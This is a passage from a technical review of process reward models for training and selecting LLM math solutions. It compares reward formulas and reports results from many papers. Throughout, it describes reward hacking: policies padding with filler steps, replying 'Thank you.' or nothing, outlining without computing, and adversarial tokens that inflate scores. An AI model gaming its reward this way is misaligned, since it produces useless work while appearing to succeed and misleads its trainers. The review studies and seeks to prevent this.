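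Random errors in the scores would do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton consider the case where the score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the score is real, so the true score never falls. In their experiments it did fall, and they think the main reason is that the outputs had left the range of the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps favouring length well past the point where it helps.

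Selection mostly applies the scorer to familiar kinds of output. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) assume only that the scorer usually ranks two outputs from the original policy correctly. They prove that, under this assumption, best-of-N with a well-chosen N produces an output that beats one from the original policy as often as any method of its kind. Reward hacking can still occur if N is too large.

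While C is rare, it barely affects their measure of error, which counts 1 for a pair in the wrong order and ½ for a pair that should be tied but isn't. On pairs from the original policy, the invented PRM's error is about 0.000013, because C appears in only one pair in 50,000. If training raises C's share to half of all solutions, with A and B in the same proportions as before, the error rises to about 0.33, even though the PRM hasn't changed.

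A scorer trained on more data can guide a policy further from its starting point before the gains level off. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL budget (the limit on how far the policy may move) or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever is smaller. They derived this relationship from a simple model of choosing among random rewards, then tested it with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

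The logarithm is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the problem with data alone. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the number of nats worth spending. A few nats of best-of-N fit within such a budget fairly easily, while a long training run may not. (The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of its kind, not PPO, and the data were pairwise preferences, so the law is only a rough guide for step labels.)

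The kind of optimization pressure matters as well as the amount. Tiwari and colleagues searched for token strings that inflate scores. Adding 100 tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score for flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also worked on problems outside the search. The Qwen PRM's average fell from 0.66 to 0.44, but in training its reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. The token search had to leave the flawed steps in place, and under the minimum rule a single bad step keeps the score low. Reinforcement learning raised the reward by removing those steps.

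### Sums that grow with length

Selection seldom adds up step scores, but reinforcement learning normally does. In the example, C wrongly beats A under both the minimum and the sum, but summing widens its lead from 0.07 to 6.93.

For best-of-N, the size of the lead makes no difference, since the highest score wins by any margin. In training it matters a great deal. Beirami and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$:

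$$\pi^*(s \mid q) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)\; e^{\,r(s)/\beta}$$

A starts out 30,000 times as common as C, and the logarithm of 30,000 is about 10.3, so C becomes more common than A if its lead in reward is larger than $10.3\,\beta$. This happens at any $\beta$ below 0.67 with the sum, but only below 0.007 with the minimum. At 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues used in the 2024 experiment that ended in filler steps, C overtakes A under the sum but not under the minimum. At R1-Zero's 0.001, C would have overtaken A under either rule, but R1-Zero had no PRM to exploit.

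A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety when rewards can grow without limit. Suppose the original policy writes a 1,000-step version of C with a probability of one in a trillion. If training raises that to 1%, the average reward rises by about 9.7, but the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, well below the limit for best-of-8. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves more generally that a KL penalty doesn't guarantee good outcomes if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially. A single step score can't have such errors because it lies between 0 and 1, but a sum of step scores is limited only by the maximum length of a solution.

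Adding up scores also changes which steps get the credit. *Stop Summation* shows this for one real solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The policy wrote three planning steps and then six working steps, several of them wrong. The PRM here gives wrong steps negative scores. A step's return includes its own score and those of all later steps, so the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps had negative returns. Two of the working steps had good scores of their own, 0.90 and 0.70, but the negative scores after them outweighed these. Leaving aside the baseline, an update on this solution makes planning more likely and working less likely. If that continues, the policy will make plans and never carry them out, which is close to what C does.

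### Correct steps without progress

C's step-correctness scores are accurate. The Qwen PRM's score was also accurate for the one empty sentence produced by the policy trained with it. A more accurate PRM of the same kind would therefore not help.

Success-probability scores treat C differently. Suppose they are perfectly accurate and the policy's chance of success is 0.30 at the start. Each restatement leaves the chance at 0.30, until C's tenth step ends the solution without an answer and the chance drops to 0. A's scores might rise from 0.45 to 0.70 and then 0.98. The comparison now depends on the rule:

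| Scores and rule | A | C | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness, minimum | 0.90 | 0.97 | C |
| Step correctness, sum | 2.77 | 9.70 | C |
| Success probability, minimum | 0.45 | 0 | A |
| Success probability, sum | 2.13 | 2.70 | C |

When the scores measure progress, A ranks first under the minimum. Under the sum, nine steps that leave the chance of success at 0.30 still total more than three good steps. Real success-probability scores are also far from perfect, and the policy trained on Skywork's scores raised them by adopting a persuasive style.

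This blind spot matters much less in selection. Nearly every solution in an ordinary sample is an attempt to reach an answer, so the PRM only has to identify the attempts that went wrong, and a step-correctness score is well suited to that. A system can also discard any solution that has no answer. Weighted voting makes this unnecessary, because C has no answer to count. A training run can also check for a final answer, but the policy may then pass the check by adding a guess to the end of C.

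### What the answer key changes

When a user asks a question, there is usually no answer key, so everything the PRM contributes is information the system didn't already have. In the example, using the PRM to pick the best of eight attempts raises accuracy to 94%, from 30% for a single attempt.

Training problems often come with a key, and the key already separates A from B and C. A learned score has to add something beyond that. For Gao and colleagues, an ORM added nothing, since it only estimated what the key settles. A PRM can add more, such as the fact that B went wrong at its second step. It also adds its mistakes:

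| Solution | Key only | Key plus sum | Key plus minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3.77 | 1.90 |
| B | 0 | 1.85 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 9.70 | 0.97 |

Scoring by the answer key alone ranks the solutions correctly. Adding the summed step scores puts C far ahead, and giving the key more weight doesn't reliably fix this. If a right answer earns 5, as it did for Gao and colleagues, A gets 7.77 and still loses to C. With a weight of 7, A would beat a ten-step C but not an eleven-step one.

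With the minimum, A still has the highest reward, and C can never match it because C can earn at most 1. But this reward still has a weakness on hard problems, where GRPO might draw three solutions like B and one like C. All four get 0 from the key, so the policy would learn nothing from them with the key alone. With the minimum added, the average reward is about 0.47. C is 0.50 above that and each B is 0.17 below, so the update favours C.

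So the key can't correct the PRM in the groups where step scores were supposed to help most. A policy could therefore learn to solve easy problems properly and write C on hard ones.

### Average reward and best reward

Even with a perfect scorer, training and selection would be after different things. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, set the two objectives side by side. Leaving out the KL penalty, standard training maximises the first of these, and a system that uses best-of-N benefits from the second:

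$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le N} R(x,y_i)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is one solution from the policy, $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are $N$ solutions drawn independently from it, and $R$ is the reward. The first expression is the average reward. The second depends on the upper tail, the small share of solutions with the highest rewards.

A policy with a higher average success rate can do worse when a scorer picks the best of several solutions. In an extreme case, one policy has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The second policy has the higher average, 50% against 30%. But if a perfect scorer picks the best of eight solutions to each problem, the first policy solves 94% of the problems and the second still solves 50%.

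Training on verifiable rewards tends to move policies in the second direction, although much less dramatically. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a common pattern in which training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while the chance of solving it in at least one of $k$ attempts stagnates or falls. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites experiments in which the original model overtakes the trained one once $k$ is large enough, and links this to a loss of diversity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that diversity falls because the reward does nothing to preserve it. A policy that repeats one right answer gets the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over all the right answers.

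Selection and training also depend on different properties of the scores. For best-of-N, only the order matters, mainly near the top. If the PRM gave B a minimum of 0.89 instead of 0.30, best-of-8 would pick A just as often. In training, the same change would give B nearly the same reward as A and slow down learning. Multiplying every score by ten also leaves best-of-N unchanged, but in training it gives the PRM ten times as much weight relative to the key and the KL penalty.

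Training can target the upper tail directly. The obvious way is to draw as many solutions per problem in training as the system will draw in use, but this takes a lot of compute. Li, Qian and Mou draw far fewer and estimate the rest by assuming that the highest rewards follow a normal distribution. On instruction-following tasks, their method gave better best-of-N results than GRPO.

Training for the best reward could backfire with a flawed scorer, because solutions like C are in the upper tail. Under the summed scores, C's rare appearances add about 0.0001 to the original policy's average reward, but about 0.07 to the expected score of its best of 1,024 solutions. Training for the best reward would therefore give C much more weight from the start than training for the average reward.

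### From reranking to reinforcement learning

Beam search and the use of scores to choose training data lie somewhere between reranking and online reinforcement learning. One can put all four in order by how common they could make C, which the original policy writes 0.001% of the time:

| Use of the scores | Limit on how much likelier C can become | Chance of C in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8 times | 0.008% |
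| Search that keeps the best of 4 candidates at each step | 4 times per step | 8% |
| Training on best-of-8 choices, 6 rounds | 8 times per round | 93% |
| Online reinforcement learning on summed scores | No fixed limit | Close to 100%, unless a penalty or an early stop prevents it |

The figure for search assumes that C's ten steps are equally likely, which makes each one about 32% likely given those before it. With four candidates per step, at least one is a restating step 78% of the time, and the search picks it because its score of 0.97 is higher than that of the first step of a real attempt. The probability of making this choice ten times in a row, and so producing C, is 8%. Best-of-N can select C only if the policy samples all ten steps in one solution, whereas search can build C one step at a time.

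When the scores are used to choose training data, selection pressure compounds with each round. If the policy learns to imitate its own best-of-8 choices perfectly, a second round of best-of-8 has the same effect as best-of-64 on the original policy, and a third the same as best-of-512. Six rounds are equivalent to best-of-262,144, though the policy writes only 48 solutions per problem. No real policy imitates perfectly, and with so few samples C might not appear in the early rounds. Unlike online reinforcement learning, this method also pauses between rounds, so a developer can read the chosen solutions or remove those with wrong answers.

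The order isn't strict. With 16 candidates per step instead of four, the search in the example writes C 98% of the time, more often than the policy does after six rounds of training on its own choices. Snell and colleagues saw real searches end in repetitive, nearly empty steps without any training. Best-of-N also fails if N is large enough. When N is about 69,000, the sample contains a C half the time, and both scoring rules pick it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind preference training, gives the same warning about large N.

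Theory also suggests that selection and training differ partly in degree. Khalaf and colleagues studied a version of best-of-N that draws a random number of solutions each time. They compared it with the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which is the same exponential formula that Beirami and colleagues give. When the two had the same average score, their KL divergences differed by less than 0.01 nats. This result assumes scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a developer can arrange by replacing each score with its rank. Summed scores in training don't have that property, and a 1,000-step solution keeps its full reward of 970.

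A failure also has different consequences in search and in training. If a search returns C, one user gets a useless answer, and a smaller N or a narrower search may fix the problem for the next question. A policy that has learned to write C does so for every user, and lowering N doesn't help because the samples may no longer include A.

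## Can process scores be converted into a safer training reward?

Researchers have proposed several formulas that convert a PRM's scores before they are used in training, so that padding and empty steps earn less. The invented solutions make these formulas easy to compare. Solution A is right, and its steps score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Solution B goes wrong, and its steps score 0.95, 0.30 and 0.60. Solution C never answers, but each of its ten steps scores 0.97. A right answer earns 1 on top of the converted scores.

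A good conversion should rank A highest and should not favour C in the hard group of three Bs and one C, where the answer key gives every solution zero.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues, whose policy had learned to write more than a hundred filler steps, proposed two conversions. Clip measures how far each score $s_k$ falls short of a threshold $\eta$, and gives nothing for exceeding it:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

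With a threshold of 0.90, Clip gives all of A's and C's steps 0, and B's steps 0, −0.60 and −0.30. The totals are 0 for A and C and −0.90 for B. Padding no longer raises the total, because no step can get a positive reward, and a filler step that scores 0.13 lowers the total by 0.77. But A and C have the same total, so only the answer reward separates them. In a group of three Bs and one C, C has the highest reward and becomes more common.

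A threshold set too high encourages the policy to write fewer steps. At 0.98, every step of A and C scores slightly below the threshold, so the totals are −0.17 for A and −0.10 for C, and each additional step like these lowers the total further.

Delta gives each step the difference between its own score and the next step's score. In a solution with $K$ steps, the rewards are

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

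The last step gets no process reward because the answer key already covers it. When training adds up the rewards from step $k$ onward, nearly everything cancels:

$$(s_k - s_{k+1}) + (s_{k+1} - s_{k+2}) + \dots + s_{K-1} = s_k$$

So the return at any step before the last is that step's own score plus the answer reward, however many steps follow. Adding more restatements of the problem to C would not increase its return. The totals for whole solutions are 0.95 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.97 for C, and they indicate almost nothing about quality. The useful information is in the returns of individual steps, such as 0.90 for A's second step and 0.30 for B's.

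Gao and colleagues also combined the two, applying Clip first and then Delta. These are the returns for B's three steps:

| Conversion | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 1.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Clip | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | −0.60 | 0 |

Clip alone penalises B's first step for the mistakes that came after it. The combination penalises only the step where B went wrong.

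The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for five epochs with each conversion, using the same PRM whose raw scores had ruined training. These are the final accuracies on MATH:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Key + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Key + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Key + Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The conversions prevented collapse in every run but added little accuracy. Across six Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, combining the converted scores with the answer key beat the answer key alone by an average of 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with sampling. The share of problems that a policy solved at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point in either direction.

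### Potential-based shaping

Delta resembles an older method that comes with a guarantee. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add intermediate rewards to a task without changing which policy is best. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, apply the method to reasoning. It assigns every partial solution a potential $\Phi$, a number for how promising it is, and replaces the original reward $R$ with

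$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(\text{after the step}) - \Phi(\text{before the step})$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, equal to 1 if they count in full. Any policy that is optimal under $R'$ is also optimal under $R$.

The reason is another cancellation. With $\gamma = 1$, the added terms sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. All solutions to a problem start from the same place. If all finished solutions also have the same potential, they all get the same bonus, and the answer key decides which is best. Suppose the potential is the PRM's score during a solution and zero at the start and the end. Then the added rewards are:

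| Solution | Added rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, −0.05, −0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, −0.65, −0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.97, eight zeros, −0.97 | 0 |

Delta subtracts in the opposite order, the next step's score from the current step's, and its rewards add up to the first step's score. The policy chooses that step, so the total isn't constant and the guarantee doesn't apply.

With full returns, a policy can learn more from a PRM than from the answer reward alone only if the conversion gives up some of the guarantee. Under potential-based shaping, the return at a step is the answer reward minus the potential of the text before that step. That potential is the same whatever the policy writes next, so it acts as a baseline. It can make learning less noisy, but on average it doesn't push the policy towards one step or another. Delta's return includes the step's own score, so it does push the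 policy towards high-scoring steps, including steps that score well for bad reasons.

### The minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* changes how training combines the scores. Selection often judges a solution by its lowest step score, so the researchers used the same rule for training. Their method, PURE, finds the worst step, $w$, and defines the return at step $t$ of an $n$-step solution as

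$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(s_t, \dots, s_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

B's returns are 0.30, 0.30 and 0. The steps before the worst one share its score because they led up to it. The steps after it get 0 because they can't change the minimum.

In practice, PURE approximates this rule by reweighting the scores so that low ones count most, and existing software then adds them up as usual:

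$$s_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\; s_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. At 0.1, the researchers' choice, B's scores become about 0.00, 0.29 and 0.03, for a total of 0.32. A's scores are so close together that its total, 0.92, is nearer to their average than to their minimum. In shorter runs, temperatures of 0.01 and 1 both gave an average accuracy of 42.8%, compared with 45.6% at 0.1. (The figures for 0.1 match those of a different run on all five benchmarks, so one set may be a copying error.)

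In the real solution about rotating a complex number, the planning steps had positive returns under summation. With reweighted scores, all nine steps have negative returns, from −0.14 at the first step to −0.32 at the fifth, which is the first wrong one. An update on this solution therefore makes every step less likely, with the strongest push against the fifth.

The researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and first tested it as a reranker. Choosing among 1,024 solutions, it reached 62.6% on MATH, against 57.4% for a majority vote. They then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One set of runs used only the answer key, another used only the PRM, and a third used the PRM on every problem and the key on one in ten.

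With summed scores, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25, whether or not it included the partial key. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the same PRM worked about as well as the key. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
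| None (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer key | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, minimum, plus 10% of the key | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the key-only run on MATH-500, although each step takes more compute because the PRM has to score every solution.

The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC 2023, a 40-problem test on which the combined run solved 33 problems and the key-only run solved 24. Over the other four benchmarks, the combined run's average lead is only 0.6 points. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points over the key alone, spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

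These figures all come from each run's best checkpoint, which makes the PRM-only runs look better than they were, because they later failed. At step 270 of one run, accuracy fell sharply while the process reward rose. The policy had started to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The researchers saw reward hacking in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone.

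These replies are short versions of C. They contain no bad step, so their minimum step score is high. C also beats A on the reweighted scores, 0.97 to 0.92. The researchers explain that their PRM processes text from left to right, so a step's score can't reflect whether anything follows it. "Thank you" could be a harmless opening to a solution and is a failure only if the text stops there. Adding the answer key for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because a policy that never answers loses the answer reward on those problems.

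Other failures came from how training combined the step scores. When the scores were summed, the policy learned to outline solutions without carrying them out. Asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven steps with headings, ending with "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but never computed a value.

When the baseline was the average reward per step in the other solutions, subtracted at every step, the policy learned to write solutions with a single step. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two solutions each have a total process reward of 0.8. A one-step solution is left with 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a five-step solution with 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. Blank lines marked the boundaries between steps, so the policy stopped writing them. One such solution gave the length of a triangle's median as $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, when the correct length is 30. PURE avoids this by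 subtracting one average from every token's return, regardless of the number of steps.

Even rewarding correct answers can reinforce bad text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on both process rewards and answer-key rewards, with the process rewards doubled. For 360 steps, many wrong solutions were long and repetitive, but this did no visible harm. At step 361, some solutions marked correct also became highly repetitive or hit the length limit, and training collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried giving repetitive solutions no credit for a right answer, but the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which their check for repeated text missed. The PRM also missed the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

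### Rewarding progress

PURE still uses step-correctness scores, which C can satisfy without getting anywhere. *Rewarding Progress* proposes a reward for the change that a step makes to the chance of success:

$$r_k = p_k - p_{k-1}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of reaching the right answer after step $k$ if a separate policy, called the prover, finishes the solution. Suppose the prover's chance is 0.4 before the first step:

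| Solution | Chance after each step | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, −0.4, −0.1 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.4 throughout | 0 throughout | 0 |

Restating the problem now receives no reward. The totals for A and B equal their answer-key rewards minus 0.4, so the PRM determines only how each total is divided among the steps. B's first step receives a small positive reward, and its second step receives most of the penalty.

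C's total of 0 is calculated as if the prover could still continue from where C stopped. This gives C a higher total than B, which is a problem in a group without any right answers. If the last score also took into account that the solution is over, C's chance would drop to 0 and its total would be −0.4, the same as B's. The scorer therefore has to detect when a solution has ended, which PURE's PRM did not do.

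The prover has to differ from the policy because ordinary training already measures progress under the policy. If the policy's chance of success rises from 0.4 to 0.5 after a step, then solutions that include the step earn an average reward of 0.5 from the answer key. Subtracting a baseline of 0.4 leaves 0.1, the same as a progress reward would give. Using the policy as its own prover can make this signal less noisy, but it doesn't push learning in a new direction.

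A different prover can reveal differences that the policy's own success rate hides. Here is an invented example for a hard problem:

| Who finishes the solution | Chance before the step | After a useful step | After a misleading step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A suitable prover | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| A prover that repairs any mistake | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The policy would need hundreds of attempts to show that the two steps differ, and the strongest prover shows no difference. According to *Rewarding Progress*, even a prover weaker than the policy can help, as long as it distinguishes between steps and isn't too misaligned with the policy. A step that helps only a solver with very different abilities may be useless to the policy in training.

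The effect of progress rewards also depends on how training assigns credit. If a step's return includes all later progress, the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping. If the values are accurate, the return is then the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step, so the choice of prover affects only the baseline. The prover can steer the policy only if each step gets credit mainly for its own progress. The guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies in that case, so an unsuitable prover could train the policy toward the wrong behavior.

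The researchers trained PRMs to predict progress and called them process advantage verifiers. In search, these were over 8% more accurate than ORMs and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. In online reinforcement learning, they gave a sixfold gain in sample efficiency over ORMs. These effects are larger than those Gao and colleagues found, but they are measured against a learned outcome model, whereas Gao and colleagues compared their rewards with the answer key.

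*SHAPE* (2026) also uses potentials, but estimates them with rules instead of a learned PRM and adds a discount that depends on length. In the shaping formula, a discount below 1 slightly penalizes even a step that leaves the potential unchanged. With a potential of 0.4 and a discount of 0.98, each of C's restatements would earn 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.008. The method also gives more reward for progress from an unpromising position than for small refinements near the end. It improved accuracy on several benchmarks while using fewer tokens.

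### Conditional reward modelling

Zhang and colleagues link the step rewards to the final answer through a chain of conditional probabilities. Their reward model estimates $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that it was still within reach before. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps never takes such a step is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

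and the reward for each step is

$$r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

These rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, so the sum that reinforcement learning uses has a clear meaning. No reward is positive, so adding steps can't raise the total. If A's, B's and C's step scores stand in for $1-h(t)$, the totals are −0.24 for A, −1.77 for B and −0.30 for C. A's total is slightly higher than C's, but these totals are the logarithms of the products, so a seven-step version of C would again score higher than A.

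A well-trained conditional model should penalise C more than these borrowed scores do. Training pushes $S(T)$ down for every solution with a wrong final answer and teaches the model to put the first error at the labelled step. A model that had learned to recognise missing answers would give C a large penalty at the end, but the *Math-Shepherd* training data probably has few examples like C.

The researchers derive their reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential, but the original guarantee does not apply when they train without an answer key. The total reward then depends on the model's estimate for the finished solution, which can differ between two wrong solutions or be too high for one of them. The best policy under this reward is the one whose solutions are most likely to be right by the model's estimate.

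Zhang and colleagues tested the model in best-of-N, beam search and reinforcement learning, comparing it with alternatives trained on the same data. Its advantage in selection was mostly modest. When choosing among 128 solutions on MATH-500, it reached 56.6% with a Qwen-based scorer and 50.6% with a Llama-based one, beating the best alternatives by 0.8 and 2.2 points. In beam search with a budget of 100, it led by 4.2 and 2.9 points with two Qwen-based scorers and trailed by 0.3 with a Llama-based one. The comparison doesn't include majority voting.

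Labels for the first error were essential. Without them, best-of-N accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 solutions to 38.2% with 128. Using 10% of these labels raised accuracy with 128 solutions to 47.6%, and using half raised it to 55.0%.

The gains were larger in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Answer key | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
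|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | No | 36.9% | 10.0% |
| PURE | No | 42.2% | 26.6% |
| Conditional model | No | 48.5% | 43.3% |
| PURE | Yes | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| Conditional model | Yes | 49.7% | 33.3% |

Without a key, the conditional model did better than PURE with one. But its 43.3% on AIME 2024 is 13 problems out of 30, and adding the key reduced that to 10, so this column mostly shows how unreliable small tests can be. Excluding AIME 2024, the conditional model's lead over PURE, both without a key, shrinks from 6.3 points to 4.2. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and solutions filled up with repeated lines, such as "Sum of the first 9 terms". The conditional model showed no such collapse, and the policy trained with it used more expressions such as "let's check" as accuracy improved.

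The logarithm alone doesn't seem to account for the improvement. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores gave 71.4% on MATH-500, and so did using the conditional model's probabilities without the logarithm. The full method reached 77.8%. Both variants also led to reward hacking, with very short responses. This is strange for the version without the logarithm, because positive step rewards would normally encourage longer solutions, and the researchers don't explain it.

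### Using only the first error

All of these conversions still reward a policy for the size of a PRM's scores. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Its PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same model that gave full marks to a single empty sentence in Tiwari and colleagues' training run.

Training first checks each solution against the answer key. If the solution is right, every token gets a value of 1, and the PRM's scores are not used. If it is wrong, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. Tokens before that step get 0.5, and the rest get 0. If no step scores below 0.8, every token in the wrong solution gets 0. Training then subtracts the average value of the group's solutions.

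A therefore gets 1 throughout. B gets 0.5 for its first step and 0 for the other two. C has no step below 0.8 and no right answer, so it gets 0. This makes a clear difference in the hard group with three Bs and one C. The table shows how far each solution's reward is from the group's average, assuming steps of equal length:

| Conversion | Each B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | −0.23 | +0.68 |
| Minimum | −0.17 | +0.50 |
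| Progress, if the score ignores the ending | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Conditional model, using the PRM's step scores | −0.37 | +1.10 |
| First error only | +0.375 for step 1, −0.125 for steps 2 and 3 | −0.125 |

Only the last conversion makes C less likely. It also gives the policy something to learn from B, whose first step was fine.

Adding a wrong guess to C could still get around the rule. If the PRM marks the guess as wrong, the ten restatements before it count as a correct beginning and get 0.5. Liu and colleagues observed a related form of padding, in which the policy split its work into many small steps so that less text fell into the wrong part. In one example, it took 26 steps to solve a problem about linear functions, compared with four under a modified reward. The modification removes the reward from the last tokens of the correct beginning, as many as the prompt contains. Small steps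 just before the error then earn nothing, but a long enough run of restatements would still earn some reward.

Of 3,000 wrong solutions from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct beginning made up 34% of the solution on average. On the 2025 AIME, a policy failed eight problems in all 32 attempts but solved them when it continued from one of its own correct beginnings. This comparison favors the correct beginnings, because the policy got 32 attempts from each one, or up to 1,024 per problem.

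Liu and colleagues analyze how much such rewards could help in a simple model where every step is a choice between two options and only one sequence of $H$ choices leads to the answer. They prove that training with the answer key alone needs on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while rewarding the correct beginning needs on the order of $H$. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples against 20, before constants. The proof assumes that the PRM always finds the first error.

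A real PRM makes errors, but many of them are harmless here. On 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, the PRM tested found the exact first error 63.2% of the time. It placed the error too early in 25.0% of cases and found no error in 4.5%, which leaves some correct steps unrewarded but doesn't reward any wrong ones. Only the remaining 7.3% of cases, where it placed the error too late, reward a wrong step. On 300 solutions from the policy's own training, the PRM placed the error later than a stronger model did in 9.3% of cases.

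Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO and compared their reward with two other ways of using a fixed PRM. These are average accuracies on eight mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| Answer key only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Key + average step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
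| Key + share of correct steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| Key + first error only | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Adding the average step score made all three models worse than using the answer key alone, while using the first error improved all three by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Part of that gain comes from a change unrelated to the PRM, because the new method doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. When the researchers left that division out of GRPO, it also improved, to 34.0% for the 4-billion-parameter base model and 37.0% for the 8-billion one. Compared with those results, the PRM adds 1.4 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger.

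Training also made the policies better at solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Given 128 attempts at each problem from two years of the AIME, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 59.9%, compared with 53.3% after training on the key alone and 48.6% before training. The two smaller models gained 3.5 and 2.5 points over the key alone. A likely reason is that penalising only the wrong part of a solution preserves more of the approaches the model can try in later samples.

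Rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for a correct beginning gave nearly the same accuracy, but 0.9, which is close to the reward for a right answer, reduced accuracy to 33.0%, lower than training with the answer key alone. The PRM stayed fixed during training and added only about 10% to the time per step. The method used the PRM only on solutions that the answer key had marked wrong, so the method can't train a policy on problems without a key.

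## Do checked answers and retraining keep process rewards reliable?

The conversions described so far keep the PRM fixed while the policy changes. Other researchers have kept the score formula and changed the training, for example by retraining the scorer along with the policy or by giving process rewards only when the final result is good. Most of these methods also use an answer key, so their gains don't necessarily come from the process scores.

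### Retraining the scorer during reinforcement learning

Retraining a PRM on the policy's newer solutions is the obvious way to keep it accurate, but DeepSeek rejected this for R1 because it would take too many resources. Labelling steps accounts for much of the work. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that rollout labels take about ten times as much sampling as the solutions alone.

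Their method, PRIME, needs only one label per solution: right or wrong. It uses a construction from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, in which the scorer is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$. The reward for token $y_t$ compares the scorer's probability for that token with a reference model's:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

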